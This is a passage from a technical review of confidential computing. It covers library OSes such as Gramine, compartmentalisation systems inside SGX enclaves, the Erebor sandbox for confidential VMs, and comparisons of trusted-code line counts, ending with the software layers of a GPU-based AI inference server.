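The compiler did badly on the small file because each run starts about five processes, each of which needs its own enclave. Creating the enclaves took 3 of the 4.1 seconds.

Shanker and colleagues got much worse results for network programs. H2O on Graphene-SGX could handle only about 10,000 requests a second, and each took 132 milliseconds. At the same load, requests took 1.3 milliseconds on Porpoise, which could handle more than 40,000 a second. But no approach was fastest overall, and Graphene-SGX was the fastest of the three at compressing large files, since it keeps recently read data inside the enclave. It compressed and decompressed a 256 MB file in 44 seconds, compared with 67 on Porpoise and 33 with no enclave.

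The second version of SGX removed some of the limits behind these results. With the first version, developers had to fix an enclave's size in advance, and larger enclaves took longer to start. The second version lets an enclave add memory as it runs. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (Dhanraj, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) found that this cut loading times by 28–93%. At first it slowed programs by up to 58%, because the enclave must approve each page that the host adds. After the team, which includes several of Gramine's developers, optimised Gramine and the SGX driver, programs ran about as fast as with fixed memory, or faster.

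The newer hardware also helps with security. On the first version, Gramine had to make enclave memory writable and executable at the same time, so an attacker who wrote data into the enclave might be able to run it as code. The second version lets the enclave change these permissions as it runs.

### Who uses Gramine

Gramine's best-known use is in Germany's electronic prescription system. According to the Gramine project's list of users, the national digital health agency, gematik, is responsible for the system, and IBM uses Gramine on SGX to keep requests private and separate from one another. Kowalczyk and colleagues report that the system tracks prescriptions for the whole German population. They also name Tencent, JD Cloud, ByteDance and Microsoft among the cloud providers that have built services with Gramine, and count more than a hundred research papers that used it.

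This account of Gramine's adoption comes from people with a stake in its success. Four of the paper's ten authors work for Intel, which sells the processors that Gramine needs. Another, Donald Porter, declares a significant financial interest in Fortanix and Anjuna, which sell software for protected computing. The adoption is still well documented, and it shows that organisations with sensitive data want to run whole programs in enclaves, but it is little evidence of how well those enclaves would withstand an attack.

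A large body of trusted code needs regular security fixes, so a hospital that relies on Gramine needs someone to keep supplying them, even if its own program never changes. Gramine's v1.9, released in June 2025, updated a cryptographic library to fix several vulnerabilities (Gramine, 2025), and Intel released new SGX software for Linux in April 2026 (Intel, 2026).

### Whether developers reduce the trusted code later

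Tsai and colleagues' plan depends on developers going back to a working system to shrink its trusted code. The obvious objection is that they have little reason to, because the program already runs and customers can't see the difference.

Gramine's developers have carried out part of the plan. The 2017 version used glibc, a large C library, and Tsai and colleagues suggested that a smaller one, musl, could replace it for programs that didn't need all of glibc's features. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Check out what the CCC Projects have been up to!* (2022), Gramine 1.1 added that option, partly to let users reduce the TCB. An experimental version for Intel TDX also has a far smaller TCB than a confidential VM running Linux.

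The library OS itself will probably keep growing, however. Gramine supports about 170 of Linux's roughly 360 system calls, and Kowalczyk and colleagues hope to eventually match everything Linux offers ordinary programs. Each added feature lets more programs run unchanged but also adds trusted code that many programs don't need.

There is even less evidence that users split their programs. Tsai and colleagues say that Graphene-SGX can run a smaller piece of a program, such as a single library, but Shanker and colleagues found the necessary changes too invasive to try. Kowalczyk and colleagues' account of Gramine's first ten years describes no user who started with a whole program and later moved part of it out of the enclave. Some companies may have done so without publishing it, but Gramine's developers made all the documented reductions, and they made them to the software underneath the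 program.

Shanker and colleagues called these systems "stop-gaps" for developers to use while they rewrote their programs for enclaves. Lift-and-shift has since become an established way to deploy software. In July 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts widely used open-source cloud software, promoted Confidential Containers to its incubating stage. The project, which Red Hat, Intel, IBM and others started in 2021, lets organisations run sensitive workloads in protected hardware on infrastructure they don't control (CNCF, 2026).

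## The case for controlling what trusted code can do, whatever its size

There is little evidence that owners who move a whole program into an enclave or a confidential VM later reduce the amount of trusted code. Ghosn and Kogias accept this in their 2025 position paper and propose that developers restrict what each part of the trusted code can do instead of measuring the code's size. They argue that a component with no route to the outside can't leak anything, however large it is.

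### What a small TCB was for

The owner of an enclave wants to stop secrets from leaving it without permission, and a small TCB helps only by making the code easier to audit and verify. Ghosn and Kogias call pursuing a small TCB "a wild goose chase" because they think neither auditing nor verification has worked in practice.

They say that no recent research proves that all the code in a protected environment, both the application and the software beneath it, is correct. Existing proofs cover only particular properties. Audits are difficult because any program that does useful work on secret data depends on libraries, which depend on other libraries, and all of them keep changing. The hospital's image program may be only a few thousand lines long, but an auditor would also have to check every release of its image decoder and of the libraries the decoder uses.

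The argument about proofs is weaker than the one about audits, because the paper doesn't name the research behind its claim and a partial proof can still cover the property that matters. For example, Nuzzo and colleagues proved noninterference, a guarantee against leaks, for a model of partitioned programs.

Ghosn and Kogias then argue that every attack on a protected environment must come through an interface with untrusted code, since the hardware blocks all other access. These interfaces include system calls, calls to the hypervisor, virtual devices, interrupts and shared memory. They cite the Ahoi attacks, which used false interrupts and signals against both full confidential VMs and small SGX runtimes. They conclude that developers should remove the interfaces they don't need and put trusted code in control of the rest.

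In their talk slides, Ghosn and Kogias trace this idea to the confinement problem, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. The problem is how to let a program work on secret data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. Lampson's rules also cover covert channels, which are routes that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could signal a secret through the timing of its requests, even if the requests contain nothing secret.

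### One mediator or several trusted modules

Ghosn and Kogias divide the software into modules that can't use devices, handle interrupts or make arbitrary system calls. They offer two ways to connect these modules to the outside.

In one design, a single privileged component mediates all communication among the modules and with the host. If the hospital's image decoder tries to open a network connection, the mediator blocks it. Some confidential VMs already support such a component. According to *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025), AMD's SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels inside a VM, and code at the highest level can intercept events from the levels below. Intel's TDX can run up to three VMs nested inside a confidential VM, under the control of a more privileged layer.

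The other design uses separate trusted modules instead of a central mediator. One module handles the network and encrypts everything it sends, and another does the same for storage. Privileged software sets up the permitted channels in advance. For example, it might let the image decoder reach only the network module. For AI inference, Ghosn and Kogias put the model in one protected environment and the network code in another. The host has access only to encrypted prompts and responses. An extreme version treats a whole server as one module and relies on a trusted network card to encrypt and filter its traffic.

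Communication between separate environments normally has a high overhead. Two confidential VMs can exchange data only through memory that the hypervisor can read, so they have to encrypt the data. *CAEC* (2025) presents a change to the firmware of Arm's confidential VMs that lets them share memory hidden from the hypervisor. Sharing memory this way reduced the processor cycles needed for communication by a factor of up to 209. The change makes the second design more practical, but every VM that uses it has to trust the extra firmware.

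Both designs need hardware that can isolate modules and has at least two privilege levels. Ghosn and Kogias also want attestation to report the module boundaries and channels. The hospital could then check both which decoder the host loaded and that it has no network access.

### Compartments inside an enclave

An ordinary SGX enclave has no internal privilege levels, so researchers have had to build compartments by other means. One is Memory Protection Keys, an Intel feature that gives each page of memory one of 16 tags. A register in each processor core records which tags the running code may read or write. Checking the tags adds almost no overhead, and a program can change the register in about 30 cycles.

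Melara, Freedman and Bowman (2019), in *EnclaveDom*, used these tags to protect Graphene-SGX from the program running on it. An ordinary kernel keeps its list of open files where programs can't reach it, but a library OS shares its memory with the program. EnclaveDom puts the list of open files in one tagged region and other file-system records in a second. Wrappers around 32 system calls unlock the regions each call needs and lock them again when the call returns. As a test, Melara and colleagues wrote a malicious library that tries to corrupt the list of open files. It succeeded on unmodified Graphene-SGX but caused a memory fault on the EnclaveDom version.

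The prototype had gaps, however. Any code in the enclave can execute the instruction that changes the register, and EnclaveDom didn't yet prevent this. The host is a further problem because it controls the page tables, where the processor looks up the tags. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A Hardware-Software Co-design for Efficient Intra-Enclave Isolation*, showed how a hostile operating system can work with a compromised library to steal a key:

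1. The library tries to read the key. The page has a tag that the library may not use, so the processor raises a fault.
2. The host's operating system handles the fault and changes the page's tag to one that the library may use.
3. The library reads the key, and the host restores the old tag to hide the attack.

Gu and colleagues carried out this attack on a real machine. With their system, LightEnclave, the processor would keep its own protected record of each page's tag and block any access where the page table doesn't match that record. The measurement would also include the tags. In software, LightEnclave removes stray copies of the instruction that changes the register. It keeps the copies it needs in short gates that check a secret random number, so an attacker who jumps into the middle of a gate can't pass the check.

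*Spons & Shields* (Sartakov, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2021) isolates components without tags. Its compiler inserts a check at each memory access that could fall outside a component's permitted region. A Spon is a component with its own code and memory, and a Shield is the boundary around one or more Spons. The paper's example is a medical-records service with a web server, a PHP interpreter, a PostgreSQL database and the OpenSSL library. Because Shields can nest, OpenSSL can read the web server's data to encrypt it, but the web server can't read OpenSSL's keys.

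| System | What it isolates | What enforces the boundary | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnclaveDom | The library OS's file records from the program | Memory tags | 0.8% and 6.4% of the time spent in two system calls, about 50% in three others |
| LightEnclave | Session keys for encrypted connections, or the SQLite database library | Memory tags checked by modified SGX hardware | Up to 2% lower throughput with isolated keys, up to 4% with SQLite |
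| Spons and Shields | Processes, libraries and the library OS | Checks inserted by the compiler | Negligible for the web server's OpenSSL, 10% for PostgreSQL, 22% for PHP, 21–57% for Python's cryptographic modules |

The LightEnclave figures are estimates. Gu and colleagues tested most of their hardware changes in Intel's emulator, which couldn't run the crucial check on each memory access. They then measured speed on an ordinary processor, adding 19 cycles to each enclave entry. Their abstract gives an overhead of up to 4% for isolating keys, but in their detailed results isolating keys slows programs by at most 2%, and the 4% comes from inserting records into SQLite.

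As with partitioning, the slowdown depends largely on how often data crosses a boundary. Python had to copy its data into and out of each cryptographic module. When the processor's built-in instructions made encryption fast, copying took up a large share of the running time and reduced speed by 38–76%, even before the compiler's checks. OpenSSL avoided this because it could work directly on the web server's memory.

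Compartments can also make a library OS faster. Graphene-SGX normally creates a new enclave for each process, which is why the GCC compiler ran so slowly on it. LightEnclave runs several isolated processes in one enclave. Starting a small program took about 32 milliseconds instead of 1.8 seconds, and GCC ran 5 to 10 times faster. Calls between compartments stay inside the enclave, so the host can't drop or replay them as it could with calls between Panoply's microns.

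These systems keep the whole program in the enclave, as the library-OS builders want, and apply the partitioners' principle of least privilege inside it. Developers still have to decide which component may see which data, but a mistake does less damage. With Glamdring, a secret that the developer overlooks may end up in memory that the host can read. A badly drawn compartment boundary exposes a secret only to other code in the enclave, which an attacker would still have to take over.

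### Erebor and compartments in confidential VMs

The kernel in a confidential VM can isolate processes from one another, but it can also read every process's memory. Veil and NestedSGX use AMD's privilege levels to create an enclave inside the VM that the VM's kernel can't read. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) objects that the program in the enclave can still send the enclave's data out.

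This matters when the owner of the data doesn't control the program. Suppose the hospital sends its scans to a company that analyses them in a confidential VM. The VM keeps the cloud provider out, but the company chose all the software inside and could copy the scans. Erebor, a system for Intel TDX, is designed so that the hospital doesn't have to trust the company's program or kernel. It works as follows:

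1. The VM's firmware and a small monitor load first, and the hardware measures them. The monitor scans the company's kernel and won't start it if it contains certain sensitive instructions, such as those that control access to memory. The kernel has to call the monitor for those operations.
2. The company's program starts in a sandbox with a library OS based on Gramine. It loads its files and creates its threads before any client data arrives.
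3. The hospital attests the monitor and sends it the scans over an encrypted connection. The monitor copies them into the sandbox. From then on, the program can't write to memory that it shares with other sandboxes, and the monitor kills it if it makes any system call other than to exchange data with the client through the monitor.
4. The monitor pads the result to a fixed length, encrypts it and returns it to the hospital. When the session ends, it erases the sandbox's memory.

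In tests on five kinds of service, Erebor slowed programs by 8.1% on average. The largest slowdown, about 13%, was for llama.cpp running a 7-billion-parameter language model. Programs also took 11.5–52.7% longer to set up their memory. Because sandboxes can share read-only data, eight copies of the language-model service needed about 8 GB of memory instead of 36 GB.

With Erebor, the client also doesn't have to trust the library OS to keep the data secret. Unlike in an SGX enclave, Gramine shares a sandbox with the program, and the monitor blocks its exits as well. Zhang and colleagues put the monitor at under 5,000 lines of code, compared with 57,000 for the kernel of Gramine-TDX, the experimental version of Gramine for confidential VMs.

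The prototype is incomplete, though. It passes client data through a debugging interface instead of the planned network connection, and it lacks one of the hardware protections that should keep the kernel from jumping into the monitor's code. It also supports only programs that run on the CPU, so it excludes services that use GPUs.

Work from 2026 adds controls over which code may run. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a system for parties that want to compute together but don't trust one another. Each component declares the interfaces it needs, and if it requests more than a manifest allows, an agent in the VM discards it before it runs. The agent signs the manifest with a key tied to the VM's attestation, so the parties can verify the permissions as well as the software, much as Ghosn and Kogias recommend. *PS-UIE* (2026) presents a system that measures the code of ordinary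 programs in a confidential VM and controls whether it may execute.

### Whether a confined library is harmless

Ghosn and Kogias give the example of an AI inference engine that uses vector libraries, which do arithmetic on long lists of numbers. In their view, such libraries are harmless as long as they "do not (or cannot)" communicate with other components.

In an ordinary enclave, a vector library can read the decryption key even if it never does so in normal use. The claim is therefore plausible only if something prevents the library from reading the key. It doesn't apply to a vector library that simply runs on Gramine in SGX.

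A confined library can still return wrong results. If the hospital uses one to analyse scans, a faulty or malicious version could hide a tumour without sending any data to the host. Ghosn and Kogias limit their argument to confidentiality and say that existing compartmentalisation methods can protect integrity. Those methods stop the library from overwriting another component's memory, but they can't show whether its answer is correct. The library therefore remains part of the TCB if the hospital relies on the result.

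Erebor has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues assume that the company is "honest but curious", meaning that it returns correct results but may try to collect the data. They suggest that clients can check its honesty by sending the same request to several providers and comparing the answers. That would be expensive for routine use and would expose the scans to more providers' software.

A library can also hide secrets in outputs that it is allowed to produce. It could encode part of one patient's record in the last digits of another patient's result. This is harmless if both results go only to the hospital that supplied the records, but not if the service keeps data in memory and the next result goes to a different customer. Erebor prevents this by giving each client a separate sandbox and erasing it afterwards. The fixed output length also stops the program from leaking data through the size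 of its results. But the program can still leak data through how long it takes to answer, and Zhang and colleagues leave timing and other side channels out of their threat model. They suggest sending results at fixed intervals, which would make some clients wait longer. These measures don't protect secrets that the client shouldn't learn, such as the company's model weights.

### The code that does the controlling

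A design with a single mediator works only if the mediator is correct, as Ghosn and Kogias acknowledge. It has to handle every kind of interaction that the modules might legitimately need, and a mistake in handling any of them could leak data. They describe it as a "single small privileged piece of code", so size still matters for this component. Supporters of a small TCB could fairly say that this is their own principle, applied to the mediator instead of the program. The mediator is also more realistic to verify because it is much smaller than a whole program and its libraries. *PS-UIE* describes VeriSMo, one such component for confidential VMs, as a verified security module.

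Not every system has such a small mediator. Both EnclaveDom and Spons and Shields trust the entire library OS, and when LightEnclave runs with Graphene-SGX, the library OS itself acts as the monitor. Spons and Shields also trusts the compiler. Its library OS has to check every memory address that a component passes to it, or the component could make it read another component's data. The prototype does this for the 30 system calls that the experiments needed, out of the 119 that take such addresses.

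Separate trusted modules avoid dependence on one mediator, but the network module still has to parse whatever an attacker sends while holding the encryption keys. Heartbleed was a flaw in this kind of code. If OpenSSL had run in its own module, Heartbleed could not have read the image-analysis module's memory, but it could still have leaked the keys and any unencrypted messages in OpenSSL's own memory. LightEnclave's division of OpenSSL would protect the session keys better, because it separates them and the code that uses them from the rest of the library.

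Even then, the code that holds the keys has to answer requests from code that an attacker may control. Gu and colleagues leave it to developers to ensure that a compartment's replies don't reveal its secrets. Ghosn and Kogias list designing good interfaces for untrusted components as an open problem.

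## How much code is trusted

In 2017, three research teams counted the trusted code in Graphene-SGX, the library OS now called Gramine. Tsai and colleagues, who built it, counted 1,348,000 lines. Shinde and colleagues, who built the rival system Panoply, counted 1,326,000. The paper on Glamdring, a tool that splits programs automatically, reports about 718,000. Counts for Panoply vary far more. Tsai and colleagues put it at 10,000 lines, but Shanker and colleagues counted 134,000 in 2020.

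| Who counted | Graphene-SGX | SCONE, or its imitation Porpoise | Panoply | Glamdring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | 1,348 | 187 | 10 | – |
| Shinde and colleagues | 1,326 | – | 10 | – |
| Glamdring team, including Memcached | 747 | 149 | – | 43 |
| Shanker and colleagues | 1,255 | 204 (Porpoise) | 134 | – |

The figures are in thousands of lines, and only the Glamdring team's row includes the program that runs in the enclave.

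Excluding the program, Graphene-SGX is 6.0 to 7.2 times the size of SCONE or Porpoise in all three counts that allow the comparison. Its ratio to Panoply varies much more, from 9 to 135, depending on what each team included.

### The C library

In Tsai and colleagues' count, the library OS has 34,000 lines of code, the shield that checks the host's replies has 22,000, and glibc has 1,292,000. Glibc is the standard C library on most Linux systems, and nearly every C program uses it to handle things like memory, text and files. The library OS and its shield make up only about 4% of the total.

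SCONE's count is much lower mainly because it uses musl, a C library of 88,000 lines. If Graphene-SGX used musl, its total would fall by 89% to 144,000 lines, less than SCONE's 187,000. Gramine later offered musl as an option, but musl doesn't suit programs that need glibc's extra features.

Without the C libraries, Graphene-SGX has 56,000 lines of code and SCONE has 99,000, though outsiders can't check SCONE's figure because its source code isn't public. Porpoise has only 1,934 lines in the equivalent layer. Part of the difference may be that Porpoise relies on Intel's software development kit (SDK) for basic enclave functions, while SCONE has its own library for them.

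Some of the numbers Tsai and colleagues quote don't match their table. They write that Graphene-SGX is 9 times larger than SCONE, but the figure in the table is 7.2. In their introduction, they count the code outside the C library as 53,000 lines for Graphene-SGX (56,000 in the table), 97,000 for SCONE (99,000 in the table) and 20,000 for Panoply (10,000 in the table). The first two differences are small. The third is probably because Panoply's developers published two counts, one with automatically generated code and one without.

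### How Panoply's advantage shrinks

Shinde and colleagues report that Graphene-SGX is 127 times larger than Panoply. They divided 1,325,978 lines of code by 10,425, but the two counts differ in what they include.

Panoply's 10,425 lines are only the code that its developers wrote. Each Panoply enclave also contains about 9,200 lines that an Intel tool generates to pass data across the enclave boundary. Shinde and colleagues include these lines when they say that Panoply adds about 20,000 lines to a program, but not when they compute the ratio. (They also describe more than half of the 20,000 as generated, while their table gives 47%.)

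The bigger problem is how Shinde and colleagues count Intel's SDK. They include its 119,234 lines in Graphene-SGX's total but not in Panoply's, even though they built Panoply on it. According to Tsai and colleagues, Graphene-SGX trusts nothing in the SDK except a component that approves new enclaves. Shanker and colleagues also say that Graphene-SGX doesn't use the SDK and that Panoply does.

Correcting these points one at a time gives the following:

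| What the count includes | Panoply | Graphene-SGX | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10,425 | 1,325,978 | 127 |
| Generated code added to Panoply | 19,625 | 1,325,978 | 68 |
| Intel's SDK moved from Graphene-SGX to Panoply | 138,859 | 1,206,744 | 9 |
| OpenSSL added to both, as the program in the enclave | 395,650 | 1,463,731 | 4 |

The third row overstates Panoply's trusted code, because the SDK includes code that runs outside the enclave. Glamdring counts only 24,688 lines for the SDK, about a fifth of the SDK count used in that row. With that figure, Graphene-SGX would be about 27 times the size of Panoply. The SDK versions differ, so the true ratio between the two support systems is uncertain, but it is probably between 9 and 27.

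The last row matters most to someone who has to trust the whole enclave. Graphene-SGX's enclaves are only three to four times larger than Panoply's when the count includes the programs and libraries from Panoply's four case studies. Shinde and colleagues hope that automated tools will soon be able to verify Panoply's 20,000 lines, but the proof would not cover the much larger program that runs alongside them.

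Panoply also does less. Tsai and colleagues note that it supports 256 functions and checks the host's replies for only 91 of them, while the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems defines 1,191. They argue that a shim and a library OS would be similar in size if they supported the same functions. The counts without C libraries fit this view, but nobody has tested it by building one of each with matching functions.

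The totals above leave out the last row of Shanker and colleagues' table, which gives 40,493 lines for Graphene-SGX, 3,004 for Panoply and 1,209 for Porpoise. That row appears to cover support code outside the enclave. They say that the table includes such code, and in their supplement they describe Porpoise as having one shim inside the enclave and another outside. Omitting the row probably removes slightly too much from Graphene-SGX's total, because the layer named there also has a trusted part. Adding the whole row back would raise the ratio of Graphene-SGX's total to Panoply's only from 9.4 to 9.5.

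The paper also describes the trusted library OS as "a few hundreds of thousands of lines". That matches neither of the counts in its table, which are 31,742 lines for the library OS alone and about 1.25 million with glibc.

### Memcached in three enclaves

Glamdring compares complete enclaves for the same program, the key-value server Memcached. This count is the most useful of the four for a developer choosing an approach.

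| Lines in the enclave | Glamdring | SCONE | Graphene-SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached and its event library | 12,450 | 28,807 | 28,807 |
| Generated code and added checks | 5,662 | – | – |
| musl | – | 105,885 | – |
| Network encryption | – | 14,606 | – |
| Graphene | – | – | 693,221 |
| Intel's SDK | 24,688 | – | 24,688 |
| Total | 42,800 | 149,298 | 746,716 |
| Size of the compiled enclave | 0.77 MB | 3.3 MB | 4.1 MB |

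Glamdring's enclave has 29% as many lines of code as SCONE's and 6% as many as Graphene-SGX's. Splitting Memcached accounts for little of this difference. The split keeps 16,357 lines of the program out of the enclave, but the generated code and checks add 5,662. Leaving out the musl C library saves 105,885 lines, more than six times as many as the split keeps out.

Intel's SDK, which the partitioning tool does not change, makes up 58% of the Glamdring enclave, so the advantage of partitioning depends heavily on how one counts the SDK's code. With Shanker and colleagues' count of 119,545 lines for the SDK, the Glamdring enclave would have about 138,000 lines, only 8% fewer than SCONE's. Their count is probably too high for the code inside an enclave.

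The other two columns also have problems. The SCONE column has no separate entry for the shields that check the host's replies, although Tsai and colleagues report 99,000 lines for them. The Graphene-SGX column includes Intel's SDK, which Graphene-SGX's developers say it doesn't use. The 693,221 lines for Graphene are little more than half of what the other teams found. The Glamdring team gives no breakdown of that number, so it may reflect a narrower count of glibc.

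### Lines and megabytes

In the Memcached test, Graphene-SGX's enclave has five times as many lines of code as SCONE's, but the compiled enclave is only 24% larger. Much of the counted source code apparently isn't compiled into the enclave.

A line count usually covers a project's source files, and a compiler may skip many of them. The glibc source, for example, includes versions of the same function for different processors, and any one build uses only some of them. Shinde and colleagues state that their glibc figure covers the whole codebase, including code for specific platforms. Shanker and colleagues used SLOCCount, a program that skips blank lines and comments but counts files whether or not the compiler used them. Their count for glibc is 1,222,912 lines, and the other two teams' figures are 1,157,000 and 1,292,000. The three figures for glibc's source code are fairly close, but they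 don't measure how much of glibc ends up in an enclave.

Binary size has its own problems. Shinde and colleagues measured these enclaves:

| Program | Panoply | Graphene-SGX |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 5.9 MB | 64.7 MB |
| FreeTDS | 6.1 MB | 65.8 MB |
| H2O | 8.0 MB | 80.8 MB |
| Tor | 13.2 MB | 71.0 MB |

By this measure, Graphene-SGX's enclaves are 5 to 11 times larger. The system libraries take up about 64 MB of each one, yet the Glamdring team's whole Memcached enclave on Graphene-SGX took 4.1 MB. The difference may be partly because Shinde and colleagues compiled their programs with debug symbols, which are notes for programmers that take up space but never run. Most of their sizes are also for enclaves that didn't work, since three of their four programs crashed or hung on the Graphene-SGX release of the time.

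A better measure of compiled code is the size of the code segment, the part of a binary that holds the processor's instructions. It leaves out debug symbols and most data. It also works for software whose source isn't public, which matters for software that runs on GPUs.

### Kernels for confidential VMs

A confidential VM contains a whole operating-system kernel, so it starts with more trusted code than an enclave. In *Gramine-TDX*, Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) compared three Linux kernels with a small kernel they had built from Gramine. They counted only compiled lines, which makes their figures more meaningful than counts of whole source trees. The full Linux source has more than 20 million lines, but only about a tenth of them are compiled into Ubuntu's kernel.

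| Kernel | Lines compiled | Binary | Code segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, Linux 5.19 | 2,048,000 | 68 MB | 19.5 MB |
| Linux 5.19 configured for Intel TDX | 2,046,000 | 56 MB | 19.5 MB |
| Linux 6.1 configured for Amazon's Firecracker | 1,067,000 | 27 MB | 8.6 MB |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 1.2 MB | 0.7 MB |

The Linux kernel configured for TDX confidential VMs is almost as large as the ordinary one. Firecracker's configuration roughly halves the kernel by leaving out features that its small, short-lived virtual machines don't need.

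Kuvaiskii and colleagues describe Gramine-TDX as about 50 times smaller than a typical Linux kernel in binary size. It has 36 times fewer lines of code than Ubuntu's kernel, and its code segment is 28 times smaller. Compared with Firecracker's kernel, it has 19 times fewer lines and a code segment 12 times smaller.

The 57,000 lines consist of about 40,000 from Gramine's library OS and 17,000 new ones that let it run as a kernel. The developers estimate that only about 5,000 of these need security analysis and hardening against the host. But the 57,000 lines don't seem to include two other parts of Gramine-TDX, the cryptographic library mbedTLS and a small parser for configuration files. Kuvaiskii and colleagues say that about 90% of the code is reused once they count all the libraries and tools. If the 17,000 new lines are the other 10%, the total is about 170,000. Some of those lines belong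 to tools that never run in the VM, so the trusted kernel probably has between 57,000 and 170,000 lines, and even the higher number is a twelfth of the size of Ubuntu's kernel.

Gramine-TDX stays small by leaving the file system and the network software to the host. It starts and runs a program as follows:

1. The hypervisor starts the VM with TD-Shim, a minimal firmware written for TDX. TD-Shim measures itself and the Gramine kernel, then starts the kernel.
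2. The kernel reads the program's Gramine manifest and adds its hash to the measurements. It then loads the library OS, whose hash is in the manifest.
3. The library OS starts the program in the processor's unprivileged mode. The kernel and the library OS run in privileged mode, so the program can't read or change their memory, as it could in an SGX enclave.
4. When the program opens a file, a simple driver passes the request to a helper program on the host, which uses the host's own file system. Gramine then decrypts the file or checks its hash.
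5. Network traffic goes through a second helper on the host. Gramine doesn't encrypt this traffic, so the program has to do so itself.

The missing code limits what Gramine-TDX can run. It supports only one process, so it can't run shells such as Bash, which need to start other programs. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine learning frameworks, work because they can run as one process with many threads. But Gramine-TDX doesn't support GPUs. Kuvaiskii and colleagues argue that these restrictions don't prevent adoption because many cloud programs already meet them. That is reasonable for a small web service, but the lack of GPU support excludes most servers for large AI models.

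Gramine-TDX is also slow at input and output. Programs that mainly use the processor and memory ran less than 25% slower on average, but some that relied heavily on files or the network fell to 6% of their normal speed. The developers chose simple drivers that are easier to review, and one of these handles a single file request at a time.

A kernel count leaves out everything that runs on top of the kernel. Gramine-TDX doesn't use a C library, but most programs include glibc. With Tsai and colleagues' 1,292,000 lines for glibc added to both systems, Ubuntu's total is only about 2.5 times larger than Gramine-TDX's. This overstates glibc's share, because the glibc figure counts lines in source files, while the kernel figures count only compiled lines. Still, a small kernel reduces the total much less than the kernel comparison suggests.

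All these counts also leave out the compiler and the hardware vendor's own code. The vendor's code includes Intel's quoting enclave on SGX and, on TDX, the module that creates and protects confidential VMs.

### What a PyTorch manifest lets in

Even a simple AI program can bring a lot of software into an enclave, as with programs that use PyTorch. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple* (Lee, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2020) describes running PyTorch on Graphene-SGX without changing the program. One of its examples is a company that adds an AI feature to a video editor and fears that competitors will steal the model from customers' computers. The paper lists SGX, the library OS and the whole machine-learning application as trusted, but it doesn't give the number of lines of code.

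In Gramine's *PyTorch PPML Framework Tutorial*, a short Python script loads a photo of a dog and AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising images. It then writes the five most likely labels to a file, with "Labrador retriever" first. The script runs on the processor, without a GPU.

The script is tiny, but the program that the enclave starts is the Python interpreter. The manifest then adds what the interpreter and PyTorch need:

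- It makes Gramine's versions of the standard C libraries visible to the program, along with the host's /usr and /etc directories, where Python and PyTorch look for libraries and settings.
- It makes the directory with the installed Python packages visible too.
- It lists trusted files with their hashes. An entry can be a whole directory, in which case Gramine's signing tool hashes every file in it and in the directories below.
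- It lists one file, the result, that the enclave may use without any check.

Making a directory visible doesn't make its contents trusted. Listing whole directories as trusted is convenient, but it can let in thousands of files that nobody has looked at individually. The hashes keep the host from changing those files, but they don't show that the program needs them.

The basic example also accepts command-line arguments and environment variables from the host, which Gramine warns against. For example, the Python interpreter can run a short program passed on the command line, so a host that controls the arguments could make the enclave run the host's code. The measurement would stay the same because it covers the interpreter and the manifest but not the arguments, and counting the lines of code in the enclave would not reveal the problem either.

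In the confidential version, the user encrypts the photo, the list of labels and the model before sending them to the cloud. The manifest moves these files and the result to an encrypted area, so no unchecked file remains. It also adds a certificate, four of the host's network configuration files, and a library that fetches the decryption key after attestation. This protection adds trusted code but leaves the Python script unchanged.

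### Code that is present, loaded or reachable

The PyTorch manifest permits far more code than the script uses, so the amount of trusted code depends on what is counted. The largest count covers the code that is present, which is everything the manifest allows the enclave to load. A smaller count covers only the code that the enclave loads into memory during a run. The smallest covers reachable code, which some input could cause to run. When the script labels a photo, for example, it may load PyTorch's training routines but does not need to call them.

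None of the four counts of Graphene-SGX measures any of these exactly. Counts of glibc's source files include code that the compiler never used, so they exceed even the amount of code present. Kuvaiskii and colleagues' kernel figures are closer because they cover only compiled code, but a running kernel will not use all of it.

Reachable code seems like the fairest measure, because code that can't run can't leak anything by itself, but it is hard to measure. Source analysis often can't determine where a call leads, so it tends to include code that never runs, while a test run misses any reachable code that the test didn't use. Python makes both problems worse because the choice of which module to load can be made while a script is running, even from a name the script receives as text.

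Reachability also depends on the attacker. An attacker who has found a memory error may be able to use return-oriented programming, which chains together fragments of code already in memory, including fragments of functions that the program never calls. All loaded code then matters. If the attacker can also make Python load another module, code that is present but not yet loaded matters too.

A developer can shrink the TCB by removing code that the program doesn't need. Tsai and colleagues consider this one of the two main ways to do so, along with dividing the program among several enclaves. They point to unikernels, which combine one program with only the operating-system functions it uses. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) covers the same problem in AI software and draws on earlier research into debloating, the automatic removal of unused code. For the PyTorch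 example, the simplest step would be to replace whole directories in the manifest with a list of the files that the script opens. This would reduce the amount of code present, but the libraries that PyTorch loads would stay the same size.

### An AI server, layer by layer

A server for a large language model needs much more than the PyTorch example, mainly because it uses a GPU. An SGX enclave can't include the GPU and Gramine-TDX can't use one, so such a server usually needs a confidential VM with an ordinary Linux kernel. With NVIDIA's GPUs, the main layers are these:

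| Layer | What it does | Is the source public? | Lines counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Runs the virtual machine | Yes | 2,046,000, compiled for TDX |
| glibc | Provides basic functions to programs | Yes | 1,157,000–1,292,000, source files |
| CPython | Runs Python programs | Yes | No comparable count |
| PyTorch | Builds and runs neural networks | Yes | No comparable count |
| Numerical libraries | Do arithmetic on the processor | Some | No comparable count |
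| Serving engine | Schedules requests and generates text | Often | No comparable count |
| CUDA libraries | Do arithmetic on the GPU | Mostly not | No comparable count |
| GPU driver | Connects programs to the GPU | Kernel part only | No comparable count |
| GPU firmware | Controls the GPU from within | No | No comparable count |

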